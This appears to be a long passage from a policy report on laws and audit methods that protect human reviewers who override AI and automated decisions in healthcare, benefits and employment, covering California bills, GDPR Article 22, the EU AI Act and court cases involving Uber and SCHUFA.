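AB 2575 was originally broader. In April 2026 a committee of the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), which licenses therapists, discussed the concern that the bill's ban on retaliation might shield staff from any professional accountability. Ortega then amended the bill so that it barred only punishment by an employer "based solely on" an override and still required the worker to meet the standard of care.

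The June version, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2575* (2026), would also have let staff request a list of the AI systems their hospital used, with a summary of how each one worked and how it had been validated. Ortega dropped these provisions before the final vote. They would have helped clinicians decide when to override, but they would have been expensive. The University of California had estimated that complying with the April version would cost it about $30 million a year, mainly for auditing systems and getting data from their suppliers, according to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading* (2026). Capitol Weekly reported a separate estimate of $3 million to $7 million a year from the Labor Commissioner's office.

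The final text of AB 2575 kept the ban on retaliation and a limit on how companies could defend themselves when patients sued. A company that made or used a faulty system could not have cleared itself by arguing that a health worker's failure to override the system broke the chain of responsibility, though it could still have argued that the worker shared the blame. This clause would have limited the practice Elish describes, in which blame falls on the person nearest the machine.

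### The arguments over AB 2575

The nurses' union sponsored the bill. Union president Sandy Reding argued in National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills* that nurses are the last people who can catch an error before it reaches a patient, and that employers want them to keep quiet when a machine overrules them. Carmen Comsti, who handles the union's government relations, told Capitol Weekly that speaking up for patients is part of a nurse's legal role. On this view, a nurse who is punished for rejecting bad advice is being punished for doing what her licence requires.

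Supporters of the bill could also cite a 2023 experiment that the Assembly's analysts described. Clinicians diagnosed lung and heart conditions correctly 73% of the time without AI, 76–78% of the time with a good model, and only 62% of the time with a biased one. This is a reason to want clinicians to override more often when a system is wrong, but it is weaker evidence for the bill because nobody in the experiment faced punishment, and a ban on retaliation can't help someone who doesn't notice the mistake.

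Hospitals, insurers and doctors' groups argued that the bill would put patients at risk. The California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), a letter to state senators, warned that staff could reject potentially life-saving information "without review or supervision". It also warned that a hospital could face legal action for correcting a clinician's mistake through discipline or peer review, in which colleagues assess the clinician's work.

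The hospitals sent that letter on 18 August, and Ortega amended the bill three more times before it passed. The final text let an employer enforce its written procedures, except any that required workers to accept the system's output. It also let the Labor Commissioner consider evidence that the employer had acted for another reason, such as poor care. A hospital could therefore have disciplined a nurse who ignored a sepsis alert without examining the patient, if it could show that the missing examination was the reason. But it would have had to defend that decision to a state official, so some hospitals might have avoided justified discipline.

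Technology groups objected mainly that the bill was too broad. TechNet and its allies said the April version could cover note-taking and scheduling software that poses little risk to patients. The final definition included only AI systems that aid decisions about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care, and excluded appointment booking and payments. This change addressed much of their complaint, but not the objection to greater liability.

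### The two reasons for the veto

Newsom said he vetoed the bill because the "solely based on" standard was impractical and the Labor Commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge clinical standards, according to *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight.

The word "solely" causes difficulties because employers rarely punish someone for one reason alone. A manager who wants to get rid of a nurse can usually find another reason, such as a late arrival or an incomplete chart. If that reason played any real part in the decision, the nurse was not punished solely for the override. Legislators had added the word to reassure people who thought the protection went too far, but it may have made a claim too hard to win. The federal bill avoids this problem by requiring only that the override be a contributing factor.

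Newsom's other objection is harder to assess. Under the final text, the Labor Commissioner did not have to rule on whether a worker had met the standard of care. But if a hospital said it had punished a nurse for poor care, the Commissioner would still have had to decide whether that was the real reason. She could often have done so without medical knowledge, by checking what the manager wrote at the time and whether other nurses received the same punishment for the same lapse. If the records didn't settle the matter, she would have needed to know whether the care was actually poor. The state could have solved this by having her ask a professional licensing board for an opinion.

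Newsom did not mention the clause on patients' lawsuits in his veto message, as the doctor Azra Bihorac points out in Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). Neither of his objections applies to it, so legislators could try to pass it separately.

### What AB 1979 grants and omits

AB 1979 requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to take reasonable steps so that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" when AI informs a patient's care (quoted in GovBuddy's *AB 1979*). According to a law firm's summary, Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026), these organisations also may not use AI to perform a licensed professional's functions independently, or to direct unlicensed staff in performing them. Professional boards can act against violations.

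An earlier draft of the bill, from April, went further and would have required organisations to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on a system's output, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). In *AB 1979 (Bonta)*, the hospital association's lobbyist Mark Farouk objected to an earlier version, partly because he thought it failed to separate AI that merely informs clinical decisions from other uses. The association took no position after the bill was changed, according to its *Bill Tracker*.

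It is unclear whether the law will change much. *加州新法 禁AI獨立執行醫療任務 須確保由專業人員判斷決策*, a Chinese-language World Journal article that draws on the Mercury News, reports that spokespeople for Bonta and the nurses' union could not name a current use of AI that the law would ban.

AB 1979 permits clinicians to disagree with a system but doesn't protect them if their employer punishes them for it. A nurse could argue that a hospital fails to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' judgement if it disciplines everyone who overrides. If a board agreed, it could hold the hospital's clinicians or managers responsible for the breach, but AB 1979 doesn't entitle the nurse to her lost wages.

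SB 947, another law that Newsom signed, may help the reviewer indirectly. From July 2027, an employer in California can't discipline or dismiss someone based on software output alone. A person must support the decision with other evidence, such as a supervisor's review. That could protect the reviewer if a program flags her as slow, unless her supervisor agrees.

### Older rights to refuse and stop work

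Legislators who want to protect overrides can draw on older rules about physical danger. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the US government required offshore operators to give all personnel stop-work authority, the right to halt an operation they believe is unsafe. US railway track workers have the right to challenge safety arrangements in good faith and to stay off the track until the challenge is resolved. US workplace safety law gives employees in general a narrower right to refuse dangerous work. EU aviation law protects people who report safety problems but does not give them a right to stop work.

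| Rule | When it applies | Belief required | Burden of proof | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offshore stop-work authority | Imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm | That such a danger exists; the risk must be one a person could reasonably expect | None set for individual claims | Regulator can act against the operator; the rule creates no claim for the worker |
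| Track workers' challenge | Safety arrangements may break the railway's own rules | Good faith | Worker shows the challenge contributed to the punishment; railway must then prove it would have acted anyway | Reinstatement, back pay, damages, and up to $250,000 in punitive damages |
| Refusal under US workplace safety law | Real danger of death or serious injury, with no time to call an inspector | Good faith, and a reasonable person would agree | Punishment would not have happened without the refusal | Labor Department can sue for reinstatement and back pay |
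| EU aviation reporting | A report of an incident or hazard | None beyond the report itself; wilful misconduct and gross disregard of risk lose protection | None set | National law; staff can also complain to a designated body |

The US Supreme Court upheld the right to refuse dangerous work in *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980). A maintenance worker at a Whirlpool factory had fallen to his death through a wire screen high above the floor. Twelve days later, a foreman told two colleagues to work on the screen. When they refused, the company sent them home, withheld pay for the last six hours of their shift, and gave each a written reprimand. Their case was unusually strong because someone had just died doing the same job.

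The right to refuse dangerous work would do little for most reviewers of automated decisions, because it covers only danger to the workers themselves. A wrong sepsis alert endangers a patient, and a wrong debt notice may leave a claimant unable to pay rent. A worker also has only 30 days to complain of retaliation, and only the Labor Department can take the case to court.

The track workers' rule is a better model for overrides. A worker who honestly believes that the arrangements break the rules can stay clear while the railway looks into it, without having to prove that a train is coming. Offshore rules similarly let anyone call a halt, but only the person with final authority over work on the facility can decide that it is safe to resume, and someone must record that decision in writing. A reviewer who puts a case on hold is in much the same position, so a law could protect an honest hold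 until a named person resolves it, and require better grounds for changing the decision.

Like the comparison with Toyota's cord, this one is weaker when a delay hurts someone waiting for a payment. The protection might therefore need a time limit, after which the payment goes ahead unless someone has found a reason to stop it.

### Whether workers use these rights

Company policy gave workers on Deepwater Horizon the authority to stop work years before the government required it. In a survey of the crew the month before the explosion, about 46% of respondents thought some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations, according to the 2011 report of the national commission that investigated the disaster. We can't blame the explosion on that fear, because the crew also misread a pressure test that should have warned them, and people don't stop work they believe is safe.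 But the survey shows that a company can grant stop-work authority without convincing its staff that they can safely use it.

Complaints from US railway workers suggest that retaliation mostly follows reporting something. The US Labor Department said in 2012 that it had received more than 900 retaliation complaints from railway workers since 2007, and that almost 63% involved punishment for reporting an injury. The count doesn't include workers who challenged an unsafe order without being punished, or those who were too afraid to challenge one. A low number of complaints about refusals could therefore mean that the right to refuse works well or that hardly anyone uses it.

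Aviation reports are an even poorer guide to courage, because EU law requires pilots, controllers and engineers to report many kinds of incident, normally within 72 hours. But that duty may be useful, because a pilot who has to report can't easily look like a troublemaker for doing so. An employer could get some of the same effect by requiring reviewers to put certain cases on hold, such as any debt that a payslip contradicts, so that they are following a rule instead of defying a machine.

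### Reporting a danger and stopping it

Most whistleblower law protects people who report a danger but leaves the decision to stop it to someone else. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, follows this pattern for companies that develop the most powerful AI models. It protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, their manager or a colleague with power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident.

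If the company retaliates, the employee has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the employee anyway. The Right to Override Act uses much the same test. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous channel for reports and give the employee monthly updates on the investigation.

California's SB 53 protects an engineer who messages her manager about a model's strange behavior, if the law covers her job and she has reasonable cause to fear a catastrophe. If she also halts the training run, the law doesn't protect that action. The company could say it fired her for the halt and not for the message, although it would have to prove this. Another California law protects employees who refuse to take part in something illegal, but a dangerous training run may be legal. The AI Whistleblower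 Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, focuses, like SB 53, on people who disclose problems.

There are good arguments for treating reports and halts differently. A mistaken report usually does a company less harm than a mistaken halt, and it leaves the decision with someone who may know more. If the law protected every halt, a company could find it hard to remove an engineer who repeatedly stopped runs for poor reasons.

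These arguments assume that the person who receives the report has time to act on it. At Knight Capital, an employee who wrote a memo during the 45 minutes would have been protected, but her memo would not have prevented the losses. Where harm builds up quickly, the law could protect someone on duty who briefly halts the system, if she has the same reasonable belief that the law now requires for a report. It need not protect her if she refuses to restart the system after someone responsible has looked at her concern.

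Even the Right to Override Act protects reporting more strongly than overriding. A court could award a fixed sum of up to $20,000 to someone punished for an override, but up to $100,000 to someone punished for a complaint. The section on complaints also covers exercising a right under the act, so a clinician could try to claim the larger amount by arguing that her override did that. If courts accepted this argument, the difference would largely disappear.

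### A nurse who overrides a sepsis alert

Suppose a hospital's software warns a nurse that a patient may have sepsis. Hospital policy gives her 30 minutes to start a standard set of tests and fluids. She examines the patient, who has asthma and a weak heart and has just used an inhaler that can raise the heart rate. She thinks the inhaler explains the alert and worries that extra fluids would harm his heart. She holds off on the treatment and calls a doctor, who arrives after 50 minutes and agrees with her. The hospital gives her a written warning for missing the deadline by 20 minutes. The warning also mentions that she arrived late for work twice that month.

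Under the Right to Override Act, the written warning counts as punishment. She acted within her role and judged that the override was right for the patient, so her decision appears to qualify for protection. She would then have to show that the decision contributed to the warning, which should be easy because the delay was the time she spent on the override. The hospital would have to prove that it would have issued the same warning without the override. It might succeed if it warned every nurse who arrived late twice, but it would probably fail if others had arrived late as often without being warned.

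Under the final text of AB 2575, she would have to show that the warning was based solely on her override. She could lose if the Labor Commissioner believed that her late arrivals had played any real part, even a minor one. Without the late arrivals, the case would depend on the 30-minute policy. The bill let employers enforce written procedures, except those that required staff to accept the system's output. The hospital could enforce a rule to examine the patient within 30 minutes, but she obeyed that rule. It could not have relied on a rule to start treatment within 30 minutes of every alert, because that would leave her no way to disagree.

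The case gets harder if the nurse was wrong and the patient did have sepsis. The federal bill would still protect her from the hospital if she had honestly judged the override appropriate, though the patient could sue. Under AB 2575, the hospital could argue that it punished poor care, and the Commissioner would face the medical question that worried Newsom. The Commissioner could check whether the nurse examined the patient and called a doctor promptly, but might need an expert to judge whether a competent nurse would have waited.

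Neither bill is law, so a nurse in California today would need other protection, such as an older state law that covers hospital staff who complain about the quality or safety of care. If a hospital knows about such a complaint and punishes the person within 120 days of it, a court presumes retaliation unless the hospital can show otherwise. The nurse would therefore be safer if she had reported the faulty alert in writing before she received the warning. The hospital could still say that it was punishing the delay, but it would need evidence.

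## What the law counts as meaningful human involvement, and how to check it

European data protection law gives organisations another reason to make their overrides real. The law treats a decision as solely automated if nobody was meaningfully involved in it, even if an employee clicked to approve it. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers such decisions when they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, such as the refusal of a benefit or the loss of a job.

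An organisation may make these decisions only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. It must also tell people that it decides this way and roughly how the system works. If it relies on a contract or consent, people can give their own view, contest the result and demand that a human look at the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards.

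An organisation avoids these duties if its staff are meaningfully involved, so it has a motive to describe them as reviewers. The person affected can lose protection as a result. If a court accepted a 36-second look at a claimant's file as meaningful involvement, she would have no right under Article 22 to a more careful review, though she might have had that right if the software had decided alone.

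### Authority and competence

Article 22 doesn't define "solely", but guidelines that European regulators adopted in 2018 explain it. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), quotes them. Under the guidelines, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". The reviewer must have "the authority and competence to change the decision" and must consider all the relevant data. If the reviewer routinely applies the machine's result without influencing it, the decision is still solely automated.

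The Spanish authority adds a list of things to examine, which covers all four conditions for a real override. It illustrates the need for time with a reviewer who must check 100 reports of 100 pages each in a day, or about 21 pages a minute. On information, it suggests that reviewers may need to know what the system left out as well as what it used. It also tells organisations to look for pressure on reviewers, such as a cap on how many decisions they may dispute or harm to those who dispute them. But this list is advice, and a court may accept less.

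### The Uber drivers

Judges in Amsterdam have disagreed about how much proof of a review they need. Uber's software flagged several drivers for possible fraud, and the company closed their accounts. Uber said that a specialist team investigated each flag and that two team members had to agree before the company closed an account. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this explanation and found the human involvement meaningful, according to the law firm De Clercq. A month later, in a short decision, the court found that Uber had dismissed other drivers solely by automated means and ordered the company to reinstate those drivers, UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reports.

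The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for the first group of drivers in April 2023. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling, Uber had not shown that its team's work was much more than symbolic. Nobody at Uber had spoken to the drivers. The court also had no examples or figures for drivers the team had contacted between a temporary block and a final decision. Eurofound (2023), the EU agency for working conditions, reports that the court rejected Uber's "human in the loop" defence. Uber later incurred €584,000 in penalty payments for not complying with the ruling.

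The District Court relied on Uber's description of its procedure, while the appeal court wanted evidence that the procedure made a difference. A rule that two employees must agree is weak evidence of that, because if both see only the software's fraud signal, the second is unlikely to notice what the first missed.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions about drivers. The case began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator CNIL. PPC Land reports that the Dutch authority found that between 2018 and 2022 software had suspended drivers after a fraud flag and permanently removed some with persistently low ratings, with no human involvement. Uber has appealed. According to the Greek news site Newsbeast, the company says that it never automated permanent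 deactivations and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. The fine doesn't show other companies how much human involvement is enough, because the authority found none.

A collective claim published by Rechtspraak, the website of the Dutch courts, alleges that Uber also breaches Article 22 when its software sets a driver's pay for each ride and chooses who gets the ride. The court has not yet ruled. If the claim succeeds, Uber would probably have to change how the software sets pay and allocates work, because an employee could hardly approve every ride while the passenger waits.

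### When another company supplies the score

A bank might argue that its loan decisions are not automated because an employee signs them, even if she always follows a score bought from another company. The EU's Court of Justice considered this arrangement in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. A loan applicant whom a lender had turned down asked SCHUFA about the score. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision.

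The court held that calculating a score can be an automated decision under Article 22 if the company that receives the score relies decisively on it for its own decision. Without this rule, the lender could say it didn't know how the score was calculated, and the agency could say it hadn't decided anything.

It remains unclear how closely a lender must follow a score for this rule to apply. The agency may also not know how closely each lender follows its scores, because one lender might refuse everyone below a certain score while another treats the score as one item in a long file. The same reasoning could apply to companies that sell scores for job applicants or tenants.

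### The British test and the "red" candidates

Article 22A of the UK GDPR now defines a decision as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". According to the UK Information Commissioner's report *Meaningful human involvement*, a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority, discretion and competence to alter it.

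The Commissioner's office examined how employers use software that scores job applicants. Most employers said the software only supported their decisions, because a hiring manager looked at the scores and chose who went forward. But the evidence indicated that they were making solely automated decisions in practice, because managers focused on the candidates with high scores and were unlikely to look at the others.

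In one of the report's case studies, software labels candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review everyone, but he concentrates on the greens, looks at some ambers and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The report counts the red candidates' rejections as solely automated. A green candidate in the same recruitment round may have had a proper review, so the test applies to each decision, not to the whole process.

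By the same reasoning, the benefits reviewer who spends ten minutes on each of 30 cases and six seconds on each of the other 570 is probably meaningfully involved in only the 30. The office also can't count the software designers' work as human involvement. The Commissioner rejects this because the designers finished their work before anyone made a decision about a particular person.

British employers risk less than those in the EU by admitting that a decision is automated, because they may make solely automated decisions if they apply the safeguards in Article 22C. These include telling candidates about the decision and letting them contest it. But the rule also lets employers automate more rejections, and candidates then have to find the mistakes themselves.

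### What the AI Act asks of providers and deployers

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for oversight of a high-risk system between the provider, which develops it, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider's duties are in the European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the text as amended in July 2026. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to:

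- understand what the system can and can't do, and spot when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- stop the system safely.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Requiring separate confirmation is stronger than requiring two people to agree, since one might simply go along with the other. EU or national law can waive the requirement for police, border control and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate.

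The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to think that even correct use may create a serious risk. It must keep any automatic system logs it controls for at least six months.

Article 26 doesn't settle whether overseers must have enough time to review each case. A deployer could appoint ten well-trained people with full authority and give them a total of 6,000 cases a day. It might argue that this is enough because the article leaves it free to organise its own resources. A regulator could reply that people who have 36 seconds per case lack the necessary support. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that many teams offer an organisational chart as proof of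 oversight. A chart identifies the person responsible but doesn't show whether she has time to review the cases.

The rules on automation bias have a similar weakness. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the Act concentrates on providers and so neglects design and working context as causes of the bias. A provider can warn people about the bias in the manual, but the deployer controls the caseload. Awareness alone may not help much, since the research Green cites found that the bias persisted despite training.

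Organisations also have longer to prepare than they expected, because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Duties for uses such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to National Law Review. Duties for AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery apply from 2 August 2028. Article 22 of the GDPR already applies, so an employer that rubber-stamps a machine's rejections can break the law before either date.

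### What evidence California will accept

From 1 July 2027, California's SB 947 requires a person to corroborate any decision to discipline or dismiss an employee if the decision relies primarily on an automated system. The enacted text, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), lets this person use either the data behind the system's output or "other relevant corroborating or supporting information", which "may include" supervisors' evaluations, personnel files and witness interviews. The employer can therefore use evidence from outside the system but doesn't have to.

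Some descriptions make the law sound stricter than it is, perhaps because an earlier version was stricter. The California Legislature's *SB 947*, an analysis of that earlier version, describes a duty to have a human reviewer conduct an "independent investigation" and compile supporting information. The final text dropped that requirement.

Suppose software flags a benefits reviewer for dismissal because she finished 480 cases a day while her colleagues averaged 600. A personnel officer opens the same records, counts 480 and corroborates the output. The count is correct, but it doesn't show that she spent two of her six hours on 12 overrides, all of which stopped wrong debts. The officer has confirmed that the output matches the software's data without learning why she was slower.

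SB 947 does give the personnel officer more than permission to object. If he looks further and concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it to discipline or dismiss her. But SB 947 doesn't explicitly protect the officer. It forbids retaliation against employees who use their rights under it or help to enforce it, so he would have to persuade someone that refusing to corroborate the output counts as helping to enforce the law.

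Once someone has shown that the employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer must prove that it followed the rules or didn't rely primarily on the system. The definitions don't explain "primarily", so employers can argue about what it means. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, and a dismissed employee can't sue for lost wages under this law, according to a second National Law Review article.

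### Which conditions the laws name

The table compares these rules with the four conditions for a real override.

| Rule | Time | Information | Permission | Protection from penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with the 2018 guidelines | Not named | Competence; all relevant data | Authority to change the decision | Not named |
| UK Article 22A, as the Commissioner reads it | Only that the person can act before the decision applies | Competence | Authority and discretion | Not named |
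| AI Act, Article 14 (provider) | Not named | The system's abilities, limits and output | The system must allow people to override and stop it | Not named |
| AI Act, Article 26 (deployer) | Perhaps, as "necessary support" | Competence and training | Authority | Not named |
| SB 947 | Not named | The system's own data, or other information | Employer can't use an output the reviewer finds wrong | Reviewers not named |

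None of these rules specifies how long a review should take or how many cases one reviewer may handle. A legislator could hardly set one figure for both parking fines and cancer scans, but could require each organisation to set its own figures and show that it has enough staff to meet them.

Protection from penalty is missing altogether, although the Platform Work Directive includes it. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), suggests that organisations train reviewers to feel confident that they can reject an output without negative consequences. The draft also covers workload and targets, but it is guidance, presented as a tool rather than a checklist.

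These rules also don't require companies to measure how many errors their reviewers catch. A company can meet every condition in the table on paper and still have reviewers who miss most errors. A court could also find that a careful reviewer with full authority was meaningfully involved even if she missed a well-hidden error. An organisation that wants to know whether its overrides work therefore has to test more than the law requires.

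### What an override rate can't show

Most organisations could begin by counting how often reviewers reject the machine's output. The Dutch draft recommends this as a starting point for further investigation, and it can't be more than that. If e is the share of outputs that are wrong, c the share of wrong outputs that reviewers reject and s the share of correct outputs that they reject, then

override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × s

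A single override rate fits many combinations of these three numbers. If the benefits office makes 6,000 decisions a day and its reviewers override 60, the rate is 1%. Any of these situations could produce it:

| Situation | Wrong outputs | Wrong outputs stopped | Correct outputs rejected | Wrong outputs that go through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good software, perfect reviewers | 60 (1%) | 60 | 0 | 0 |
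| Poor software, weak reviewers | 600 (10%) | 60 | 0 | 540 |
| Reviewers who reject 1% of cases at random | 300 (5%) | 3 | 57 | 297 |

The override rate is more useful if the office also knows how often the software is wrong, for example from checking a random sample. An auditor can then calculate the largest share of errors reviewers could be catching, without watching them work. If 5% of outputs are wrong and reviewers override 1%, they catch at most a fifth of the errors (1 ÷ 5), and fewer if some of their overrides are mistakes.

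A manager who sets a target for the override rate will distort the measure. If reviewers have to override at least 3% of cases, they can change a detail in harmless ones. If the manager wants a low rate, reviewers can avoid overrides by altering the answers they enter until the software gives the result they want, as some Polish advisers did.

### Planting known errors

An auditor can use seeded errors to tell these explanations apart, because the auditor knows which outputs are wrong. The Dutch draft compares the method to mystery shopping. Airport security staff are tested in much the same way, with false images of weapons added to X-rays of real bags.

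The office might plant 60 errors over a month, about three each working day, and model them on mistakes the software has made, such as the debt based on averaged earnings. The claimants should be fictitious, or the software should remove each planted case after the review, so that nobody receives a false debt.

Suppose the reviewers catch 12 of the 60 planted errors, or 20%. Because the sample is small, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 32% (the 95% confidence interval), which still rules out perfect reviewers. The catch rate also gives a rough error rate for the software. If reviewers override 1% of outputs, catch a fifth of the errors and override no correct outputs, about 5% of outputs must be wrong. A catch rate of 12% to 32% would put that figure between about 3% and 8%. To measure the catch rate to within five percentage points, the office would need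 about 250 planted errors.

These estimates assume that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. A manager who wants a good result can plant obvious errors, such as a debt of $9 million. Someone who won't be judged on the result should therefore supply the errors, and should include difficult cases from past appeals. Planting too many errors also distorts the test, because people search harder when they keep finding them.

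A reviewer can catch all 60 by rejecting everything, so the auditor also has to check a sample of the reviewer's other overrides to see how many correct outputs she rejected. If every fake claimant has a new account and no phone number, the staff will soon learn to recognise them and tell each other.

The results are weak evidence about any one reviewer. With ten reviewers, each would see about six planted errors. Someone who catches 20% of errors would miss all six about a quarter of the time, and even someone who catches 40% would do so about one time in 20. An office that disciplined everyone who missed all six would often be punishing bad luck, and would teach reviewers to look for planted cases instead of wrong decisions. It would do better to tell staff that it plants errors, report results for the whole team and use the missed cases in training.

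### Time records and stop drills

Review software can record when a reviewer opened a file, which documents she looked at and when she decided. These records are strong evidence of rubber-stamping, because she can't have read a payslip she never opened. They are weaker evidence of careful work, since she could open every document without paying attention to it.

Averages can mislead here too. Suppose a hiring manager spends eight minutes on each of 20 green candidates, one minute on each of 30 ambers and five seconds on each of 50 reds. His average is almost two minutes per candidate, which might look reasonable, but an auditor who separates the times by colour will see that half the candidates got no real review.

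A reviewer who knows that someone will check her times can leave a file open without reading it. A more serious misuse is for an employer to rank reviewers by speed, as Cigna did with its doctors in the scorecards described earlier. The auditors need to know only whether the team has enough time, so they could receive records without names and delete them after each audit. The employer would then need other evidence to deal with a reviewer who never reads her files.

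An organisation has to practise stopping a whole system to test whether its people can do it, although neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires a drill.

A useful drill begins with a fault, so people have to notice it and decide what to do. In the benefits office, auditors could run a copy of the software that starts refusing every claim from one district. Suppose the fault starts at 10:00, a reviewer reports it at 10:12, a manager orders a halt at 10:40 and a technician stops the letters at 10:43. The response took 43 minutes, and the main problem was the 28 minutes spent on the decision. A drill that began with the manager's order would have measured only the last three minutes.

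Managers can make a drill look good by announcing it in advance or holding it when the most experienced person is on duty. To prevent this, the auditors could choose the time at random and include nights and holidays. They should also check that everything stopped, including letters already in the queue, and that staff could keep paying urgent claims by hand. If the drill goes badly, the organisation should first examine its own instructions, because an operator who waited for permission may have been following them.

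### Asking reviewers, and finding out what happened to them

Time records and seeded errors can show that reviewers miss or approve wrong outputs, but often not why. Interviews can help explain this. An adviser in the Polish employment offices recalled that a trainer who had helped design the profiling tool warned staff not to correct profiles, because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. The Dutch authority quotes this from Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's research. An auditor who read only the written policy would not have learned about the warning.

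In interviews with reviewers, questions about a particular case work better than general ones. Few people will admit that they don't review files properly, but a reviewer may be willing to describe the last output she doubted and still approved. The interviewer should come from outside her chain of command. The interviewer should also choose whom to interview, because managers may otherwise send their most loyal staff. In a team of ten, even an anonymous quotation can reveal who said it, so the auditor may have to report only the general problem.

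The most direct way to test protection from penalty is to track what happened to the people who used their overrides. Auditors can compare their appraisals, shifts, promotions and departures with those of similar colleagues. Suppose a larger office has 100 reviewers, and five of the 20 who overrode most often (25%) left within a year, compared with eight of the other 80 (10%). The difference deserves attention but could be chance. The frequent overriders may also have been worse at the job or newer to it.

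The auditors should therefore read the appraisals and compare their dates with changes in override rates. If a reviewer overrode 4% of her cases before her manager criticised her speed and 0.5% afterwards, the criticism may have changed her behaviour. If her colleagues' rates fell in the same month, the software may have improved instead. A manager who wants to hide a penalty can write "poor teamwork" instead of "too many overrides", so the auditors also need to check whether people with similar records but fewer overrides received the same criticism.

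This check requires a list of who overrode what, and a manager would need the same list to punish reviewers for overriding. The Dutch authority warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm openly. An employer could give the list to its data protection officer or an outside auditor, who would compare the records and report only totals to management. If the totals suggested retaliation, someone independent would have to investigate the individual cases, with the reviewers' consent where possible.

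Data protection law covers reviewers as well as claimants. An employer in the EU needs a lawful reason to keep detailed records of how reviewers work, and should collect no more than the check requires. If the employer fed those records into software that chose which reviewers to dismiss, Article 22 would apply to the dismissals, and the employer would have to show that a person with authority and competence had properly considered each one.
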